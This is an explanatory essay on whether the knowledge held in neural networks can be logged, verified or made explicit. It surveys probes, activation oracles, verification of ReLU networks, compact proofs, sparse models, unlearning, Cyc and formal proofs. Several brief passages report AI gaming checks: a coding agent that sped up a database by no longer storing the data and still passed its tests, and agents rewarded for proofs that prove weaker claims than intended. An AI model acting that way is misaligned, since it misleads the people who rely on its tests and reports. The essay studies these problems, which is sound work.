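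The experiment shows that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, which is the kind of link that reason logging requires. It doesn't show that the link from Dallas to Texas means "is in", because the model might simply associate "Dallas" with Texas, as it might "cowboy". The experiment alone is therefore not enough to log two judgements, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. To support logging the first, researchers could test whether the same link also helps the model reject "Dallas is in Ohio". Lindsey and colleagues also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

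### Putting activations into words

Some researchers train a language model to describe activations in sentences. In a method called LatentQA, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) gave a model instructions, such as to adopt a persona, and saved its activations. They then trained a copy of the model to answer questions about the instructions from the activations alone. The copy's answers are already propositions, and a user can ask it about anything, including goals.

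The answers are hard to check because a fluent description may come from the describing model's own general knowledge rather than from the activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) therefore tested a more broadly trained version of the describing model, which they called an activation oracle, on models with known secrets. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a word without saying it, and the oracle had to name the word from that model's activations. The oracles could often recover such secrets, although they had not been trained on activations from models modified in this way.

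Many other tests are less demanding. Millicent Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model used to describe another model's activations could pass several common tests without access to those activations, using only the text of the prompt. A fair test therefore needs to compare the describing model with one that sees only the text.

Another check is to train a second network to reconstruct the activations from the description. If it succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activations. But if the two networks are trained together, the descriptions could end up encoding that information in wording that helps the second network but misleads a human reader.

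### Many readings of one state

Suppose a log contains the entry "Judgement: Paris is in France". The internal state that this entry describes might instead mean that most people think Paris is in France, or that this text's author would say so. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about human language in 1960. In his example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit parts", and pointing at more rabbits won't show which meaning is right.

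Truth probes may track something other than truth because of how they are trained. Researchers train them on statements with settled answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that such statements are usually also easy to verify online and widely believed. A probe could track any of these properties and get the same score. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found are ambiguous in a similar way. The model may have come to believe that it is conscious, or the direction in its internal activity may track what the character it is playing would say. Lampinen and colleagues consider their results consistent with role-playing.

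A log would also grow without end if it included everything that logically follows from a model's beliefs, such as "the museum is closed on Mondays or the Moon is made of cheese".

Chalmers's fairly simple answer to this last problem is to log only current attitudes, or only the most significant ones. On the problem of meaning, he draws on philosophical theories of what gives a mental state its content. In some of these theories, content depends on what normally causes the state, and in others on what the state goes on to cause. He thinks neither kind of theory is enough alone, but together they rule out many readings. Facts about the system's surroundings can narrow the choice further.

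With Othello-GPT, for example, researchers could distinguish "this disc is black" from "this disc belongs to the player about to move" because the two differ on White's turn, and they could check their choice against the legal moves. Truth is harder to test this way because there is no equivalent set of legal moves to check against. Researchers can still use popular myths, which are widely believed but false, to distinguish truth from common belief.

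Some critics object that an AI system has no mind and so has no beliefs to log. Chalmers replies that researchers can use broader notions of goal and representation that apply even to a thermostat. Others worry that a log would give the same entry for two networks that reach the same judgement in different ways and would behave differently in a new situation. Mechanism logging would record that difference. Chalmers doesn't claim that belief-based explanations should replace algorithmic ones, but he thinks they are often easier to understand and give reasons that algorithmic explanations leave out.

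These replies make thought logging a coherent aim, but how useful a log entry is depends on what it predicts about the model's behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers have lacked a systematic way to test whether attributing a belief to a model predicts what it will do in new circumstances. The paper proposes such a test and applies it to screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. A similar test for the model planning a week in the city would be to change the logged judgement from "closed on Mondays" to "closed on Tuesdays" and see whether the model moves the visit.

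## What can be verified about knowledge held in weights?

People may want to verify four things about a body of knowledge: that it contains a certain fact, that it lacks a certain fact, that it is consistent, and that the system using it stays within some limit on every possible input. A single example can show that a fact is present, but the other three are claims about every case, so no number of successful tests proves them.

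### What a knowledge base guarantees

All four checks are easy for the three-line Prolog program about capitals. The program can derive exactly four statements, two about capitals and two about where cities lie, so a reader can list them all. It can't contradict itself because it has no way to express negation.

Checking whether a knowledge base is consistent, meaning that all its statements can be true at once, gets harder as its logic gets richer. If it uses "not" and "or" to describe 100 things that may each be true or false, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations. Programs can often quickly find one in which every statement is true, but no known method is fast in every case. In first-order logic, which adds words such as "all" and "some", a search through possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there isn't, the search may never end, and Alonzo Church and Alan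 Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can settle every case.

Verifying that knowledge is absent raises the same problem, since a programmer who deletes a line may be unable to tell whether the remaining lines still imply it. But anyone can check which lines are there and follow any proof step by step.

### A limit on every input

Many neural networks use units called ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For example, a network might have one input *x* and two such units, *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), with output *h*₁ + *h*₂. Testing a million values of *x* between −1 and 1 would not prove that the output never exceeds 1 in that range, because the values between them would remain untested.

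A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, can start by tracking ranges. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This is correct but too loose, because it allows for both units reaching 1 at once, which never happens. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases:

1. If *x* is zero or more, *h*₁ is *x* and *h*₂ is 0, so the output is *x*, which is at most 1.
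2. If *x* is negative, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is −*x*, so the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Two cases cover infinitely many inputs, but each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that finding out whether any input breaks a limit is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP-complete problems have solutions that are easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find them that is always fast. The proof shows how to turn statements of logic into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the statement "*p* or *q* or *r*" becomes

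1 − max(0, 1 − (*p* + *q* + *r*))

A ReLU network can represent an "or" of three statements as a value that equals 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. It can represent "not *p*" as 1 − *p*. If the network adds up the values for *n* such "or" statements, its output can reach *n* only if all of them can be true together. Checking a limit on a ReLU network's output is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as checking the consistency of a knowledge base built from "and", "or" and "not".

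Worst cases may be uncommon in practice. The Reluplex algorithm starts with values that may break the rules for some units, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. In about eight hours of computation, they proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in one kind of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. In another test, they found an input on which a network's advice differed from the table it was meant to replace. In a third, 35 networks broke a limit the researchers had set, but they later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the limit was poorly chosen.

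*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for verification tools, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Research teams proposed these networks as test problems, and a tool may fail on many of the problems for a given network. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, a leading verifier ran out of time on 5 per cent of one set of 60,000 problems about image classifiers, and on 14 per cent of those for the hardest network. Researchers had trained those classifiers specifically to give provable answers. One classified 84 per cent of test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66 per cent that the answer would stay correct under every tiny change to the image.

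The contest's language benchmark is much smaller, at about 4,000 parameters per network. Its networks classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. Each network's input is a list of 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence, and the proof doesn't cover that model. To allow for rewording, the researchers collect variants of a sentence and draw a box around their numbers, and the verifier tries to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. A paraphrase the researchers didn't collect may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

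Verifiers may also have bugs, so the contest includes problems with known answers. (The tool in second place, Vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI system, Claude Code, over two months.)

The same methods can check consistency if the verifier joins two copies of a network. One copy could receive "Ann is married to Bob" and the other "Bob is married to Ann", and the verifier would try to prove that their answers always agree. Katz and colleagues used two copies to test whether similar inputs always get similar outputs, but succeeded only on small networks. The 2026 contest introduced a format that can express such questions. Large language models are difficult to check this way partly because of their size, and partly because the verifier would need a mathematical description of every prompt that asks whether two people are married, which nobody has.

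### Turning a network into rules

If researchers could convert a network into a short set of rules, they could check the rules instead. They have tried this since the 1990s in two main ways, either by examining individual units and writing down which inputs switch each one on, or by collecting the whole network's answers to many inputs and fitting rules to those.

Suppose a unit has five yes-or-no inputs and switches on when at least three of them are on. An exact set of "if … and …" rules needs one for every group of three inputs. Shorter sets agree with the unit less often:

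| Rules | Agreement over the 32 possible inputs |
|---|---|
| Ten rules, one for each group of three inputs | 32 |
| Three rules: on if any two of the first three inputs are on | 26 |
| One rule: on if the first input is on | 22 |

Researchers call the agreement between extracted rules and the network fidelity. It differs from accuracy because faithful rules have to reproduce the network's mistakes. The number of rules needed for an exact description depends on what the rules can express. A unit that turns on when at least ten of its 20 inputs are on takes 184,756 rules if each rule lists ten specific inputs, but only one if a rule can specify a minimum number of inputs. Networks trained on modular multiplication looked similarly messy until someone described them in terms of exponents.

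Another weakness of rules fitted to a network's answers is that their fidelity is known only for the inputs someone has tested. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores how language models might be verified using weighted automata, machines that move between states as they read a text and attach a number to each move. Mathematicians understand these machines well, but one that closely matched a large language model would probably need an enormous number of states.

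### Explanations that shorten proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a neural network to shorten a proof about its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

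Each network has one attention head and no feed-forward blocks. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 4, 7, 22 and 23, the head gives about 77 per cent of its attention to 23 and nearly all the rest to 22, so 23 gets the highest score.

A proof in this study has two parts. A program calculates a percentage from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any weights, the true accuracy is at least that high. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, of which these three show the pattern:

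| Strategy | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and the unimportance of the order of the numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. If one of these networks is right on all the simpler inputs related to a given input, it is right on that input too, so the researchers only have to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

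The sub-cubic proof saves more work by assuming the worst case for parts of the network separately. This can make the proved accuracy needlessly low, because one part's worst case may require an input number to be 5 while another's requires the same number to be 60. Moving the average effect of that number from one part to the other raised the proved accuracy from 35 to 70 per cent.

Strategies that used more understanding of the mechanism generally gave shorter proofs. Among proofs of similar length, the proved accuracy was higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Brute force proves the highest accuracy without explaining anything, so a good explanation has to make the proof short while keeping the proved accuracy high.

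The parts of a network that an explanation leaves out can make a proof based on it too weak to be useful. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained parts of the network can each shift that lead by 0.01. If the shifts are random, they will typically add up to about 0.1, and the right answer will still lead. But without information about how the shifts combine, a proof must allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they replaced several matrices with simplified versions. Each replacement caused only a small error, but the worst-case total was so large that the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle in networks with many layers.

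*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks related to the one that learned modular addition. These networks learned to predict the result of carrying out one of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and then another. Two earlier teams had given different accounts of how such networks work.

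Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and used it to construct a proof. For 45 of their 100 networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy, in about a third of the time brute force took. A proof based on one of the earlier accounts guaranteed nothing for any network. But the new proof failed completely on about half the networks, and the researchers found that many of these lacked part of the structure the explanation assumed.

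Causal interventions had not exposed the weakness of the earlier account. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the account could not correctly describe, the results still supported it. A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be partly right and the proof too pessimistic.

### How hard is it to find the explanation?

These proofs start from an explanation that someone has already found. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how hard it is to find one. They considered two problems: finding the smallest circuit, or set of units, that gives the same output as the whole network on one input, and finding the smallest that does so on every input. Both are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Unless all NP-complete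 problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit arbitrarily close to the smallest size, or one within a fixed number of units of it.

Steven Piantadosi, who argued that language models are theories of language, has said that a theory is certainly "in there". Adolfi and colleagues answer that extracting any such theory from a network could be as hard as discovering it by ordinary research.

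Their results concern the worst case over all possible networks, and trained networks may be much more orderly. Researchers may also be satisfied with a circuit several times larger than the smallest. The aircraft networks are encouraging, since Reluplex had to split on far fewer than 300 units to settle most of the questions about them. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for methods that use extra knowledge about a network or restrict its design.

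### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. At each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed every part of the network that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

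One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which gives the mark's type.

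Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation had predicted a mistake that nobody had seen, which a statement of what a network holds should be able to do.

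Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Using a larger model improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as an obstacle in November 2026. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed which mark the ordinary model produced, which suggests that sparse models could help explain the models people use.

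In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights. They set a weight to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A weight passed if its rule held up reliably on new text. About 15 and 10 per cent of the non-zero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. The rules describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it contributes.

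Limiting activations may require a smaller increase in model size. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block be active at a time. Another language model wrote descriptions of sampled neurons and used them to predict when each neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50 per cent for guessing. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's confidence in "eat". Within the range they tested, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. It is unknown whether these results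 hold for models that do more than write simple stories.

### Proving that a fact is gone

One prompt that brings out a fact is enough to show that a model has it, but showing that the model lacks it would require ruling out every prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. A model's failure to state a fact is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the fact, and sampling many answers to one question doesn't strengthen that evidence much. Gekhman and colleagues found questions that models never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts, even though a probe of their activations picked out the right answer.

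Developers face this problem when they want a model to unlearn something, such as a person's address or instructions for making a weapon. They usually train the model further so that it stops giving the answer, but this may leave the original knowledge in place. Suppose the weights add 5 to the score for the right answer, and the new training adds −6 when the question is asked in the usual way. The model no longer gives the answer, but the weights still add the original 5. The answer can return if an unusual wording doesn't trigger the −6, or if later training weakens the −6.

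A stricter test is to make a model unlearn 100 unrelated facts, retrain it on 50 of them, and ask about the other 50. If it answers those correctly, the weights must still have held them, because the retraining data did not contain them. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the weights no longer hold them, but some other kind of retraining might still recover them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran a test of this kind in 2024 and recovered most of the accuracy that unlearning had removed.

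A model may also work out a fact that its training text never stated. GPT-3.5 identified "City 50337" as Paris from the city's distances to other cities, so deleting every sentence that named Paris would not have kept the model from identifying it. Developers have better grounds for calling a fact absent if they remove it from the text before training than if they try to suppress it afterwards, but they would also have to find and remove whatever implies it.

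## Would explicit knowledge make AI systems easier to check?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model lacks a fact, partly because its weights can't be searched like text. Some researchers therefore want to build systems that store the knowledge people most need to check as readable statements. The longest trial of this idea began in 1984.

### Cyc

That year the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a knowledge base for the common sense that encyclopaedias leave out. Its entries look much like Prolog facts, with the capital of France stored as `(capitalCity France Paris)`. Lenat expected that once people had entered enough by hand, the program could learn the rest by reading ordinary text.

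Cyc's reasoning was easy to inspect. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which Cyc gave a chain of reasoning for each patient it selected. A doctor who disagreed with a choice could look for a faulty premise.

But entering the knowledge took too long. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a person-century of work had produced about a million handwritten axioms, or roughly 10,000 per person-year. Cyc later grew to about 30 million assertions after some 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about 15,000 assertions per person-year. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but the rate should have risen far more if Cyc had begun to learn by reading.

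Each assertion in Cyc cost about $7. GPTKB 2.0 got its triples from GPT-5.1 for less than a fiftieth of a cent each, so the cost of entering knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. But Cyc's knowledge was also hard to use. In 2023 Lenat and Gary Marcus wrote that Cyc had more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, because general-purpose inference over so many statements was too slow. Cyc also has no real record on public benchmarks, so it is hard to judge how well its common sense worked.

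### Designs that divide the work

More recent proposals leave most of the learning to neural networks and make only some of the knowledge explicit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes pairing an AI agent with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

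Suppose a hospital robot travels at 2 metres per second and brakes whenever someone is within a metre of it. Its world model contains the formula for stopping distance, *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* measures the floor's grip. The specification is that the robot never hits a person who is standing still. If *μ* is always between 0.3 and 0.8, the robot needs at most 0.68 metres to stop. The verifier can therefore prove that the robot meets the specification without anyone having to understand the network that chooses the robot's route.

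A world model doesn't have to be complete, and this one can ignore the colour of the walls. But Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover everything that matters to the specification and to err on the side of caution where possible, as this one does by using the lowest plausible grip.

Yoshua Bengio, one of their co-authors, proposed a related design called Scientist AI with other colleagues in 2025. It would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. In the hospital, it might assign a probability of 0.99 to the theory that the floor is dry and 0.01 to the theory that someone has spilled oil. On oil, with a *μ* of 0.1, the robot needs about 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If a collision is certain on oil and impossible on a dry floor, its overall probability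 is 0.01. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 0.001 would stop the robot from travelling at that speed. The robot could still travel at 1 metre per second, because it would then stop within 0.51 metres even on oil.

People could read the theories, but the networks that generate and weigh them would be as hard to read as any others. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the design.

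Other researchers have tried to make the learned world model itself readable. In 2024 Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis built WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do in a simple game, and revises it when a prediction fails. A person can find a rule in the program, such as one saying that walls block movement, and correct it if it is wrong. In 2025, PoE-World combined many small programs to model parts of the video games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Thane Ruthenis published a research agenda the same year for learning readable models of the real world, a far harder problem.

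Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI began as proposals. Of the components they need, proof writing has the best record as of late 2026.

### Proofs that need no trust in the prover

In a propose-and-check system, a network suggests an answer and a conventional program decides whether to accept it. If the network proposes that 91 is 7 × 13, the checker only has to multiply. If it proposes a mathematical proof, a small program called a kernel accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The proof is equally good whether the network found it by sound reasoning, analogy or luck.

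Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned these tests into statements about every input, and Claude proved for 239 test programs that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash or a memory error (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no one could test them all.

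The proofs took a few weeks and came to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The kernel of the Rocq proof checker checked them. A neural network wrote these proofs, but they were about ordinary code. Verifiers still have difficulty proving comparable limits for all but small neural networks.

In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a well-behaved rule for transforming vectors) on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of the space, other than zero alone, into itself. Claude's counterexample shows that the answer is no. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the proof, written in the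 language Lean, passed three separate proof checkers.

Other people can now use these results without relying on whatever in Claude's weights made the proofs possible. A proof is knowledge that exists outside the model, so it would remain valid if Anthropic deleted the model. But it reveals little about what other knowledge the model contains.

### Names that promise too much

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that programmers fool themselves with the names they choose. Someone who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may start to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understands.

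The three-line knowledge base about capitals looks like this after the same treatment:

```
g1(g2, g3).
g1(g4, g5).
g6(X, Y) :- g1(X, Y).
```

The inference program works exactly as before. But `g1` could now mean "manages", with Ann managing the sales department and Bob the legal department, and `g6` could mean "works in". A person reading the original lines gets most of their meaning from English words that the program does not use in its reasoning.

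A larger knowledge base is harder to misread. If this one also contained the distances between a few dozen places, a map of Europe might be the only interpretation that fit. Extra lines narrow the possible meanings of `g2`, but they are less helpful in defining a word like "harm", which people apply inconsistently.

In mathematics, an auditor can trace each name back to its definition. Go Check Yourself did this for the invariant subspace proof, expanding the terms in its main statement to confirm that they describe the right kind of space. When the auditors also removed the condition that the smaller part of the space must be closed, the proof failed, as it should, because the claim is false without that condition.

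Without such an audit, a checked proof may not prove what people think it does. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that accompanied OpenAI's mathematics papers in October did not state the theorem the paper claimed.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) shows how easily a mistranslation can make a false claim provable. Researchers asked an AI system to translate a deliberately false step into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. The system declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The paper also cites a système whose formal statements Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of the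 time, though only 60.5 per cent of the statements were faithful to the originals.

McDermott's objection therefore applies to formal domains too, but there it mainly concerns the theorem's statement and definitions, which are usually short enough for an expert to check. In an open-ended domain, any line may contain a word whose meaning is in doubt.

### Too long to read

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the version Claude wrote in Lean has 13 million lines. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has about 17 million lines. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need more than six months to finish it. *Was software just always too complex for humans?* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) notes that checkers have certified this proof as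 correct, although no human yet understands how it works.

Such a proof is fully explicit but can be as hard to understand as a table of weights. This is a problem for mathematicians who want to know why the theorem is true. It matters much less to anyone who only needs to know that it is true, because the kernel checks every line and people need to read only the statement and its definitions. People can also understand some machine proofs. The invariant subspace proof is 3,753 lines long, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a written explanation of it.

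People have to check a theory of the everyday world by comparing its very many individual claims with the world, because it doesn't end in one short theorem that a kernel can verify. A comment on the essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* gives the example that tyres are usually black. If programmers write every such fact into a system's code, the code becomes hopelessly complicated. If the system learns them instead, its learning algorithm may be simple and readable, but GPT-3's was too, and that didn't make what GPT-3 learned readable.

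*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) gives an idea of the scale. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents write a copy of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, in Lean and prove properties of each part. The agents had written 613,318 lines when 16 per cent of CPython was complete. At that rate, all of CPython would take nearly 4 million lines, and a hospital is far more complex than CPython.

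Defenders of explicit knowledge can reply that nobody has to read all of it. Cyc could show a doctor only the premises behind one decision, and programs can search the rest for contradictions. This is an advantage over weights, but it helps people find false premises more than missing ones. A doctor who reads three sound premises for choosing a patient may not notice that the knowledge base has no entry for the patient's allergy.

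### Right about the model, wrong about the world

If the hospital robot's world model leaves out spilled oil, the proof that it will always stop in time is still valid, and the robot can still hit someone. The probability of harm is at most

(probability of harm if the model is right) + (probability that the model is wrong)

If a verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, the combined bound is still about 1 per cent. Proving a bound a thousand times lower for the first term would hardly change the total.

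Software has a smaller version of this problem. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries assume a particular model of the processor and operating system, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error found by testing a verified implementation of the compression software zlib. The error was in Lean's runtime, which the implementation needs in order to run but the proof didn't cover.

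The specification may also omit something people want. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always gives back the original. Compression needs this property, but a program that left every file unchanged would have it too. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed its tests.

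Engineers can reduce the gap between a model and the real thing by testing one against the other. Andrews and Zhang's agents compared each function they copied with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that people always have to trust something, such as the hardware or the specification, but that verification greatly reduces how much. In pure mathematics, hardly any gap remains once the definitions are right, because the theorem is about the objects they define. Software has the next smallest gap, since engineers design processors to follow a written description. The gap is larger for hospitals, which have no such description.

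Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the alternatives also depend on assumptions. Tests are informative only if later conditions resemble the test conditions, and people looking for failures may miss serious ones. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this with incomplete models of steel and loads. However, a capable AI agent, unlike a bridge, may change its surroundings in ways nobody modelled, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

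### Knowledge kept elsewhere

A system can have a readable part even though its most important knowledge is in a part that is hard to read. *Limits to legibility* gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations of the game, which it could have displayed as sequences of board positions. But it relied on a neural network to judge which positions were promising, and that judgement drew on a huge number of earlier games in a way that is very hard to explain.

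*Glass box learners want to be black box* predicts that even an elegant learning algorithm will become unreadable as it learns and modifies itself. It argues that a perfectly compressed object looks like noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. The essay presents this as speculation, and there are small-scale counterexamples. The network that learned modular addition became easier to understand when it replaced thousands of memorised answers with a few circles.

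A system might also ignore its readable part. For example, a travel assistant's network might plan a Monday visit to a museum even though its knowledge base contains the line `closed(museum, monday)`. Its developers could add a checker that rejects any visit on days when the knowledge base lists the museum as closed.

Proof checkers already do this in formal domains. An AI system may have mistaken ideas about geometry in its weights, but a sound kernel won't accept a false theorem from it. The system can still prove something weaker than its users wanted, and Tolmach and Klaus warn that rewarding an agent for completed proofs gives it an incentive to do so. People can catch this by reading the theorem's statement. With the hospital robot, a checker can block any route that its theories show to be dangerous, but it can't block a route because of a spill that none of those theories mentions.
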